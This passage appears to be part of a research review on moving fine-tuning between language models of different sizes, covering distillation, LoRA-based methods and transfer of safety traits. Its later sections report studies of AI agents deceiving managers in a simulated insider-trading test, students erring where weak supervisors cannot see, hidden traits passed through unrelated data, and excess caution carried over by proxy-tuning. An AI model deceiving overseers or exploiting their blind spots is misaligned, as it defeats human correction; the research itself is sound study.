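The evidence that solution length matters is fairly strong. All five student models with 3B parameters or fewer, including two Llama models, learned more from short solutions, and all five larger ones learned more from long solutions.

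The evidence about the teacher's size is weaker. The 72B teacher was worse than the small teacher only for students of 1.5B or less, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Each student had one attempt per problem, so one answer on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, moves the five-test average by 0.7 points. The 3B student is also a special case, because its "small teacher" was the same model as the student. For that student, training on the 72B model's solutions worked about as well as training on its own.

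Mixing long solutions with short ones, or a large model's solutions with a small model's, worked better than using either kind alone. The 3B Qwen student reached 45.9% with one long solution for every four short ones, and 45.8% with one 72B solution for every four 3B solutions. Llama 3.2 3B gained only about 2 points over the better kind alone. The Qwen student's answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long solutions alone, 576 after short solutions alone and 1,249 after the mixture of long and short. Some of the students trained only on long solutions repeated the same reasoning and never stopped.

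### More examples and better scoring

The dataset may have been too small for long reasoning. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 solutions written by R1. With 8,000 solutions, even Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 50% to 45%. It passed its starting score with 16,000, while the 1.5B model needed 32,000 to pass its own. Two of the smallest models never recovered, and with all 220,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11% and Gemma 3 1B from 24% to 15%.

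The 7,500 problems used by Li, Yue and colleagues fall in the range where long solutions do the most harm, and more data removes the harm for all but the smallest students. But Luo and colleagues compare each model only with its untrained version, so they don't show that a 1.5B student would eventually learn more from long solutions than from short ones.

They attribute this to students learning the style of long reasoning before they learn to use it. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that included reflection on earlier steps rose from under 5% to about 75%, and in the 1.5B and 3B models those answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Longer answers have more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never repairs an error, a 20-step answer is correct 82% of the time and a 120-step answer 30%. On simple arithmetic,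 Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy fell by 30%.

Training a student on its own text should reduce this problem, but doesn't eliminate it. *SOD* (2026) reports that under standard on-policy distillation, a 0.6B student had lower average accuracy with Qwen3-14B as its teacher than with Qwen3-4B. When the training gave different weights to different steps of the student's work, the 14B teacher gave better results than the 4B one. The student's capacity was the same in both cases, so the earlier drop in accuracy came at least partly from unreliable scores. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reduces the gap by clipping and compressing the training signal.

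Researchers don't yet agree on how much the capacity gap matters. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) calls the cause underexplored in on-policy distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual evaluations resemble real use.

### Training on a larger model's archive

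During reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions, which developers usually discard after each update. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved them instead. Their main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths for 1,000 steps, with 4,096 solutions per step, or about four million in all. They then used the saved solutions for ordinary supervised tuning of a student model, without removing the wrong answers or labelling which ones were right.

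Wrong answers do little harm because supervised tuning makes the student more like the model that wrote the text, and that model was improving throughout the run. Sheng and colleagues started again from the 1.7B base model and trained it on the archived solutions in the order they were written. This reproduced the original run's progress on MATH-500, from about 57% to 71%. When they reversed the order, the model reached 70% within 100 updates and then fell back to 57% as the solutions got older.

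Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the archive reduced accuracy to nearly zero by step 100. Those updates include a term that pushes the student away from the model that wrote the solutions. The term cancels out while the two models are identical, but once they differ slightly, it makes the difference grow.

Qwen3-0.6B-Base was trained in three ways: on the whole archive in order, repeatedly on the 4,096 solutions from the last step, and on fresh solutions from the finished 1.7B model (distillation). On MATH-500 and the Minerva test, both uses of the archive came close to distillation, whether the student had one attempt per problem or many. On the harder tests, when the student had many attempts, training on the last step alone did worse than distillation on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, while training on the whole archive did better than distillation on BeyondAIME.

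As expected, the last step's solutions are nearly as good as fresh ones, since the model that wrote them was only one update away from the finished version. A developer can therefore train a smaller model without generating new text or even having the final weights. But the comparison is with supervised distillation, which did worse than on-policy distillation in Yang and colleagues' study (13.5% against 23.1% for the 1.7B student). Sheng and colleagues also don't compare the result with reinforcement learning on the 0.6B model itself, so the share of the gap closed is unknown. The teacher was less than three times the student's size, so the experiment provides little evidence about students that are much smaller than their teachers.

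### What limits each direction

Imitation is a good starting point when transferring from a large model to a small one. It raised Yang and colleagues' 4B student from 15.4% to 42.6%, and extrapolation added less than 3 points. In the other direction, Feng and colleagues found that imitation made a stronger student worse, while transferring only the fine-tuning shift improved it. A large teacher's whole output distribution is therefore usually worth copying, but with a small teacher it is often better to copy only the difference between its original and fine-tuned versions. Whether imitation helps depends on the teacher's skill at the task, which usually increases with size. A smaller teacher can still be worth imitating if it is better at the task than the student, as Hou and colleagues' maths teacher was.

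The student's capacity limits transfer from a large model to a small one. With the same 30B teacher and the same method, the 4B student gained 27 points and the 1.7B student gained 14. In transfer from small models to a large one, the student has more than enough capacity, and the limit is how reliably the small pair scores text that neither of its models would have written, as Feng and colleagues found with long solutions. Unreliable scores can also be a problem in transfer from large to small, as in *SOD* and in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

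Direct comparisons support only parts of this contrast. Feng and colleagues compared imitation with the shift on the same upward pair, and Yang and colleagues gave the same teacher to students of two sizes. The claim that the two directions have different limits combines results from papers that used different models, data and answer lengths. Mitchell and colleagues tested both directions together, but without training the target model.

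A direct test would be to tune a 1.7B and a 4B model on the same task, then transfer each one's tuning to the other's base model, once by imitating the tuned model and once by transferring only the shift that tuning produced. None of the distillation studies here include the large-to-small half of this test, since even reward correction has the student copy the whole teacher.

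## Moving the weight change from a reduced copy to the full model

Adding a small model's weight change to a large model can work when the small model is a cut-down copy of the large one, but it fails for most pairs of models. It is simpler than distillation, which requires training the large model again.

### Why a weight change doesn't fit another model

Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and represents each token internally as 4,096 numbers. Llama-2 13B has 40 layers and uses 5,120 numbers. There is no obvious way to apply a change in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, and eight layers of the larger model have no counterpart in the smaller one.

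Matching shapes wouldn't be enough either. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's outputs, so there is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to end up with the same order. Neuron 12 in one might respond to French text while its nearest counterpart in the other is neuron 3,051. Copying a change from neuron 12 to neuron 12 would then alter something unrelated.

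In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer weights from Llama-2 13B Chat to the 7B version. They picked 32 of the larger model's 40 layers, shrank the matrices with standard methods such as principal component analysis, and added the result to the smaller model's weights. Before this change, the 7B model scored 44.2% on MMLU. Several combinations of methods lowered its score to 22.95%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and even their strongest baseline lowered it by 5.7 points.

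They added pieces of the 13B model's own weights rather than a fine-tuning change, so this isn't quite a test of moving such a change. Ordinary supervised tuning changed weights by no more than about 0.002, while some of the values they added with the strongest baseline were larger than 1. The size of the additions may therefore have caused some of the damage.

### Low-rank adapters

The small matrices that LoRA trains are a compressed form of the weight change. In place of a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the tuned model uses

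$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Multiplied out, however, $BA$ is again 4,096 by 4,096, so an adapter is no easier to fit into a model of another size.

*LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut GPT-3's trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 but its training memory by only a factor of 3. The frozen weights still have to be in memory because the adapter learns from the whole model's output. *Train Small, Infer Large* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the frozen weights of Llama-2 13B at 26 GB in 16-bit precision and a rank-8 adapter at 64 MB. The remaining way to save much memory is to train the adapter with a smaller frozen model.

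### Offsite-tuning

In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) moved the weight change from a reduced copy to the full model partly for privacy. They had in mind a company that won't release its model and a customer, such as a hospital, that won't release its data. The company sends the customer the model's first two and last two layers, called the adapter, and a compressed version of the layers in between, called the emulator. The customer trains the adapter with the emulator frozen, then returns the adapter, and the company puts it back around the original middle layers.

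The emulator is meant to pass on a usable training signal. Adjusting the first two layers requires estimating how a change there would affect the final output, which depends on the layers in between. Xiao and colleagues made the emulator by dropping middle layers at regular intervals. For the two smaller models, they also trained the remaining middle layers to reproduce the output of the full middle section.

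The table averages their scores on eight question-answering tests.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned emulator with adapter | Adapter in full model | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6B | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 48.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | – |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | – |

Putting the adapter back into the full model closed 80% of the gap to full tuning for GPT-2 XL and 88% for OPT 1.3B. Measured from the tuned emulator's score, a stricter baseline, it closed 65% and 73% of the gap. Xiao and colleagues didn't have the computing power to tune the two larger models in full.

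The OPT 6.7B result is the most informative. Its emulator was so crude that even after tuning it scored 13 points below the untuned full model, yet the adapter trained with it raised the full model's score by 4.6 points. Training with a poor copy can therefore still produce useful changes to the outer layers. The company also wants the emulator to perform poorly, because otherwise the customer could use it instead of paying for the full model.

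Between 36% and 46% of each model's gain came from one test, WebQuestions, on which the untuned models scored between 1.5% and 8.8%. Some of that gain probably came just from learning the test's answer format.

Combined with LoRA, offsite-tuning trained GPT-2 XL 6.5 times as fast as full tuning and used 5.6 times less memory. Compared with ordinary LoRA on the full model, which is a fairer baseline, it was 3.1 times as fast and used 2.4 times less memory. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that for a model the size of GPT-3, an emulator with a third of the middle layers would still be huge. They also didn't rule out that someone could reconstruct the customer's data from the adapter, or the company's model from the emulator.

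### LoRAM: training on a pruned copy

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called LoRAM, assumes that the user has the large model and can run it, but can't fit its training into memory. The version that saves memory works in four steps:

1. Prune the large model by removing whole rows and columns of its matrices, including entire attention heads. The first four and last two layers stay intact.
2. Continue pre-training the pruned model briefly on general text. This is the alignment step.
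3. Freeze the aligned model and train a LoRA adapter on it.
4. Enlarge the adapter to the original shape by putting zeros wherever pruning removed something, and add it to the full model.

Suppose a matrix has four rows and pruning removes the third. If training changes the first entries of the remaining rows by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, the first column of the full matrix changes by +0.1, −0.2, 0 and +0.3. The third row keeps its pre-trained weights and is still used in generation. Each remaining row has a known position in the full matrix, so neither the shape problem nor the ordering problem arises.

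Alignment is necessary because pruning damages the model, and an adapter trained on a damaged model partly learns to compensate for damage that the full model doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues used about 105 million tokens of web and mathematical text for most of the alignment training, far less than pre-training uses. On Llama-2 13B, skipping alignment made predictions worse with all four pruning methods they tried. Alignment trains the pruned model on ordinary next-token prediction, so it repairs the model without directly making its internal activations match those of the original.

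The main comparison with direct training used Llama 3.1 70B. Pruning reduced it to 17.8 billion weights, which take up 8.3 GB at 4-bit precision, compared with 131 GB for the original model at 16-bit. The published 15.8-fold reduction combines a factor of just under 4 from pruning with a factor of 4 from the lower precision, which LoRA can also use without pruning.

With a LoRAM adapter trained on a general set of instructions and then enlarged, the full model solved 80.4% of the GSM arithmetic problems. It solved 75.3% without tuning and 80.7% with a directly trained adapter, so LoRAM achieved 93% of the gain from direct training. With 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference between LoRAM and direct training is within the noise. An 8B model with its own adapter solved only 55.8%.

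LoRAM helped most with arithmetic, though. On Llama-2 70B, it raised the GSM score from 52.0% to 57.2%, but the average over six common-sense tests rose only from 68.7% to 69.1%, and the share of Python problems solved within ten attempts stayed at 58.5%. Pruning at random gave 57.6% on GSM, so careful selection didn't matter for that test. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 adapters on GSM's own training problems and scored at most 79.2%, but they report no directly trained adapter for that data.

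For Llama-2 70B, overall performance improved as the pruned copy shrank from 28 billion weights to 16 billion, then fell at 10 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights does less harm to the model's existing knowledge, but that with too few, the model can't learn the task.

The memory measured during training also falls by a smaller factor than the number of weights. When Llama-2 13B was pruned to 6 billion weights, a reduction by a factor of 2.2, peak memory fell by a factor of 1.7, from 51.7 to 29.8 gigabytes. Training on the same 1,024 examples took 148 seconds instead of 206. After training, the user again needs enough memory for the full model.

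### Correcting the adapter afterwards

LoRAM depends on someone running the alignment step, and Zhang and colleagues propose that publishers such as Meta release aligned pruned copies with their models. In *EMLoC*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) object that this makes individual users depend on a well-funded institution. Their method avoids alignment by making a different kind of reduced copy and correcting the adapter after training.

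One method replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones, chosen so that the layer's output on a few examples from the user's task changes as little as possible. Splitting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into factors with an inner dimension of 1,024 halves the storage. The pair still accepts and produces 4,096 numbers, so an adapter trained next to it fits the original matrix without being enlarged.

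The correction deals with the same mismatch that alignment does. Write $W$ for the original matrix, $W^{\mathcal{E}}$ for the compressed one and $\Lambda$ for the trained adapter. The corrected adapter $\Lambda^c$ should satisfy

$$x^\top(W + \Lambda^c) = x^\top(W^{\mathcal{E}} + \Lambda)$$

for every input $x$ in the few directions to which the adapter responds. Suppose that in one of these directions the compressed layer gives 4 and the adapter adds 2, for a total of 6. The original layer gives 5, so the unmodified adapter would take the total to 7. The corrected adapter adds 1 instead.

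Applying the correction in full makes the large model's layer reproduce the compressed layer's output in those directions, including any errors introduced by compression. Lin and colleagues cap the size of the correction and find that this makes the method more robust. Emulated fine-tuning instead keeps the large model's predictions and adds the small model's change unaltered.

The method was tested on InternVL2.5-8B, which answers questions about images. The table shows averages over seven tests. The "smaller model" is the 4B or 2B model from the same family, tuned directly.

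| Size of reduced copy | Smaller model | Offsite-tuning | EMLoC | 8B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| 25% | 64.6 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 74.3 |

With a half-size copy, EMLoC came within about a point of direct tuning, while offsite-tuning did no better than tuning the 4B model. More than half of EMLoC's lead over offsite-tuning came from one test, WebSRC, and on several others all the 8B results were within a point of each other. The comparison doesn't include the untuned 8B model, so we can't tell how much of the gain from direct tuning either method achieved.

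### Models without a common origin

All three methods make the small model by cutting down the large one. A user can't tune an existing 8B model and move the weight change into a 70B model, even one from the same family, because the developer trained the two separately.

Equal size doesn't guarantee a useful transfer either. In *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Li and Wang (2026) copied a LoRA adapter from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which raised accuracy on MATH500 only from 4.6% to 6.9%. Copying small extra layers trained by reinforcement learning on the same source model raised accuracy to 22.6%. All of their transfers were between models of the same size.

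Several groups have tried to translate weight changes between models of different shapes. Tan and colleagues trained a small network, on fewer than 100 examples, to convert neurons from the 13B model into a form the 7B model could use, and found the results promising but unstable. They also initialized an adapter for the 7B model from the 13B model's weights, then trained it on 1,000 examples. This beat random initialization on three of four tests. Initializing from the 7B model's own weights did better on all four, so the 13B model's weights apparently added nothing that the 7B model's weights lacked.

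*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) matches the two models' internal representations of meaning before transferring anything. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses no data. It aligns the main directions of the two models' weight matrices, then projects the adapter from one model to the other, and reports success among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) defines the weight change by its effect on a model's activations. The method finds the rotation that best aligns the two models' activations, then solves for the weight change that would have the matching effect in the target. The paper reports consistent improvements over simpler methods for language and vision models of different widths. Those simpler methods can leave a model worse than it was, so beating them is a low bar. A comparison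 with an adapter trained directly on the target would be more informative.

Methods that work on output probabilities avoid the problem because every model predicts the next piece of text, which is how a Qwen guide could steer Llama and OLMo models. Unlike those methods, a merged adapter adds no computation during generation.

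## Safety behaviour and unwanted traits in transfer

Fine-tuning also changes what a model refuses, how it treats different groups of people and whether it admits mistakes. Some of these changes transfer between model sizes as intended. In proxy-tuning, applying the shift from fine-tuning a 7B model cut a 70B model's toxic continuations to zero, and emulated fine-tuning can combine helpfulness with harmlessness. Other properties transfer only partly, and some unintended traits transfer too.

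### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strong student picks up such properties from a weak supervisor's labels. In the main experiments, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million.

| Property | Task | Training that encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | predict from census data who earns over $50,000, at similar rates for men and women | a penalty if predictions vary with sex |
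| Robustness to new styles | judge the sentiment of reviews in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English | random noise in the word representations |
| Robustness to attack | six language tasks with misleading typos and word swaps | misleading examples in the training data |
| Privacy | continue emails without reproducing the training data | a cap on each example's influence, plus random noise |

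The researchers applied this special training to neither the supervisor nor the student, to the supervisor only, or to both. They counted a property as transferring if the student did better on it than its supervisor but worse than a large model trained on correct labels.

| Special training | Fairness | New styles | Attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | no | yes | yes | no |
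| Supervisor only | no | yes | no | no |
| Both models | yes | yes | yes | no |

The middle row is the real test of transfer, and its "no" entries understate the result, because part of each property did transfer to the student. Special training raised the supervisor's accuracy under attack from 71% to 78%. Its student became more robust than a student with an ordinary supervisor, but the student's accuracy under attack didn't exceed 78%. The student's fairness also improved, but didn't exceed the supervisor's.

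The bottom row is weaker evidence of transfer, because the student's own special training could explain the improvement. None of the three variants gives that training to the student alone, which would have separated the two effects.

Privacy hardly transferred from the supervisor to the student. With privacy training, the share of email text that an attacker could extract from the supervisor fell from 18% to 14%, but the student's rate fell only from 45% to 44%. Training the student for privacy as well brought its rate down to 26%. The weak transfer makes sense because privacy depends on the particular data a model is trained on. The supervisor's training protected its own emails, and the student trained on different ones. Larger models also tend to memorise more. Even the large model trained on correct labels was no more private than the supervisor, so privacy could not have met the researchers'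 definition of transfer.

The fairness and style results held when supervisors had 70 million parameters and students had 1 billion. Robustness to attack held less reliably. The student no longer surpassed a 70-million-parameter supervisor on robustness, even when both had special training.

An earlier pilot, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024), found that students wrote significantly less toxic text than their weak supervisors. Its narrower safety test measured how well GPT-2 medium recognised unsafe prompts after learning from GPT-2 small's labels.

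### Honesty from a smaller teacher

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to try to transfer honesty from smaller models to larger ones. In each of three model families, they tuned the smaller model on examples of admitting dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions. They gave the larger model a lighter round of the same tuning before distilling the smaller model into it. The largest size gap was from 8B to 70B.

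The test simulated a trading firm in which the model receives a tip about a secret merger. It can trade on the tip, hide the reason in its report, and keep denying it when a manager asks. The honesty data contained nothing about insider trading, but honesty tuning without distillation still cut sustained deception by teams of three agents from 62% to 30% of runs, averaged over seven models and 20 combinations of instructions and pressure.

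Onyame and colleagues report that distillation further reduced misaligned trades and deceptive reports. In one of the 20 combinations, where the instructions stressed ethics but the firm's survival was at stake, the complete method cut persistent deception from 80% to 3%. That method includes the student's own honesty tuning, so the small teacher doesn't account for the whole drop. Distillation simply trains the student to imitate the teacher, so the student may also copy the teacher's other habits.

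### Errors the supervisor can't see

A student model could behave well where its supervisor can judge it and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. They looked for it mainly in GPT-2, OPT and Mistral 7B, with some runs on Llama 3 models of up to 70B.

The students learned to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones from 4,000 comparisons labelled by a weaker model. The researchers also trained a copy of each model on correct labels and measured its confidence in the correct answer to each test comparison. Comparisons with a confidence of at least 0.75 formed the model's known region, and the rest formed its unknown region. The unknown region therefore includes comparisons the model got confidently wrong as well as those it was unsure about.

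They then gave the student a conflicting goal. In the more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 comparisons that rewarded helpfulness. In the more artificial one, whenever the student preferred a harmful answer, an extra term in the loss pushed it further in that direction. Some comparisons that a student trained only for harmlessness got right now came out wrong. The deception score is the share of these new errors that the strong model should have known to avoid and the weak model could not have caught:

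$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{new errors known to strong, unknown to weak}}{\text{all new errors}}$$

If the conflicting goal causes 100 new errors and 30 of them fall in that region, the score is 0.3.

When the models learned to score answers, every deception score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Deception scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger supervisors. The pattern was similar in preference tuning, where the student was trained only on which answer the supervisor preferred, not on the supervisor's confidence.

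Some of this rise can be explained without deception. A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so even random errors would fall within that extra knowledge more often. Yang, Shen and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 XL as supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the amount of extra knowledge. They conclude that stronger students are more inclined to deceive.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the student to keep track of what its supervisor knows, is that the supervisor's labels are uncertain or wrong where it lacks knowledge. If it gives the harmless answer a probability of 55%, the student learns only a slight preference for that answer, and a small push from another goal can reverse it. Reversing a preference learned from a 95% label would take a much larger push.

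Training only on correct and confident labels did not lower the scores, which the researchers take as a sign of a deeper mechanism. But that filter removes most examples the supervisor doesn't understand, so the student would still learn least about them. Each result also comes from a single training run. The practical danger remains under either explanation, because a supervisor can't correct errors it doesn't recognise.

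The proposed remedy is to put an intermediate model between supervisor and student, as Burns and colleagues did with their chain of models for chess. This consistently lowered Mistral 7B's deception scores and improved its accuracy, but much of the problem remained.

The closest later test, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), compared four combinations of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. It used a different measure, the share of a strong model's errors that it made confidently while the weak model was close to undecided. These "blind-spot" errors were most strongly associated with how widely the strong model's scores varied, which the researchers suggest monitoring as an early warning. Part of that association is built in, because a model whose scores all stay near the middle can't be confidently wrong. The measure also includes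 no comparison with a student trained without a conflicting goal, so it can't confirm or refute the 2024 claim about the effect of such a goal.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a student from the same base model on the numbers, without the instruction, and it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

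The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter then named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully tuned student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA, but full tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the student was trained on 500,000 different lists.

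Cloud and colleagues' theory, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* summarises it, rests on the shared starting point. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let $\delta$ be the small change that tuning made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's number outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\delta$. A student with the same starting weights has the same $J$, so one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with step size $\eta$, changes its weights by

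$$\eta J^\top J \delta$$

The inner product of the student's weight change with the teacher's is $\eta \|J\delta\|^2$, which is never negative. Learning the numbers therefore moves the student's weights in the same general direction as the teacher's, including weights that also affect other outputs.

Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls raised both by 1. The number output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.5 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 1.5 higher. A student trained until it matches this output ends with changes of 1.2 and 0.6. If the second weight also controls the preference for owls, the student has acquired 60% of the teacher's change in that weight without training on any data about owls.

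The guarantee covers the change as a whole, not each trait. If the second weight had lowered the number output by 0.5 instead, the same training would have changed the weights by +0.4 and −0.2, and the student's preference for owls would have weakened. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in practice, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed to transfer even within one model. These were also the preferences that the researchers couldn't induce by adding a direction to the model's activations.

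Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, and the inner product isn't defined for them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect subliminal transfer between sizes, but doesn't rule it out. The theory is more relevant to the pruned copies used in LoRAM, which keep many of the large model's weights.

### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialised models. Later experiments found some, but it was usually weak. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an untuned model.

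| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between sizes was typically small but far from chance. The largest gain between the two Pythia sizes was 44.8 points, so a low average doesn't make every pair safe. But the strongest Pythia results tended to require long training that damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

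The gap between students that share the teacher's base model and those that don't was sharper for a learned skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to count letters and then answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model trained on those answers and gained 16.8 points at letter counting. A Nemotron student reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training could raise it to 80.9%. The Nemotron student was of similar size, so size can't explain the failure. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces such failures to parts of the teacher's signal that are specific to one model, and shows that directions extracted from Qwen or OLMo fit the same model's text better than the other's.

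Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues discuss experiments in which a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, passed between different models through answers filtered to exclude any mention of it. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the wording, which human readers could often identify. A student model from any family can learn from such traces.

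On-policy distillation gives the student even more information about the teacher, because it provides the teacher's probabilities as well as text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, students generated continuations of ordinary documents, and a filter removed any that mentioned the target animal. A preference for bears still transferred from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Pythia 160M transferred the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8B but acquired little of it from any of them.

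Much of that signal was directly visible in the teacher's probabilities, which were higher for words like "bear" even where the student had not written them. When the researchers kept only the teacher's top tokens and left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing transferred from the 160M model to the 410M model. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD also use small models to score a student's tokens, so inspecting their training text would miss the most obvious way for a trait to reach the student.

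Keeping the student close to its starting point doesn't reliably prevent unwanted traits from transferring. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that penalties on weight changes strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences, as did a stronger KL penalty in preference tuning. They suggest this happens because such preferences are simple changes, which restricted training favours. Most of their experiments used the same base model for teacher and student, so it is unclear how far this applies between models of different sizes.

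### Side effects of the borrowed tuning

The arithmetic is indifferent to what a shift encodes, so it can carry harmful tuning as readily as useful tuning.

Subtraction removes only what the small model already did before tuning, as in the example about the capital of Australia, so even a slight bias in the training examples transfers to the large model along with the other effects of tuning. If that bias raises the small model's preference for one answer over another by 0.2 in log-probability, the shift multiplies the large model's odds of choosing that answer over the other by 1.2. With the shift multiplied by ten, as in WSPO's main experiments, the factor becomes 7.4.

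Proxy-tuning has carried over both the 7B chat model's low toxicity and what looks like its excess caution. Imitation and weak labels filter out less because they don't subtract the untuned small model's predictions, as proxy-tuning does. As of October 2026, no study appears to have deliberately introduced a known side effect when tuning a small model and measured how much of it reached a larger model through the shift in predictions alone.

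Testing the small tuned model for side effects may not be enough. In the on-policy experiments with bears, moving the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but much less of the bias reached the student. A developer would have to test the large model after the transfer as well.
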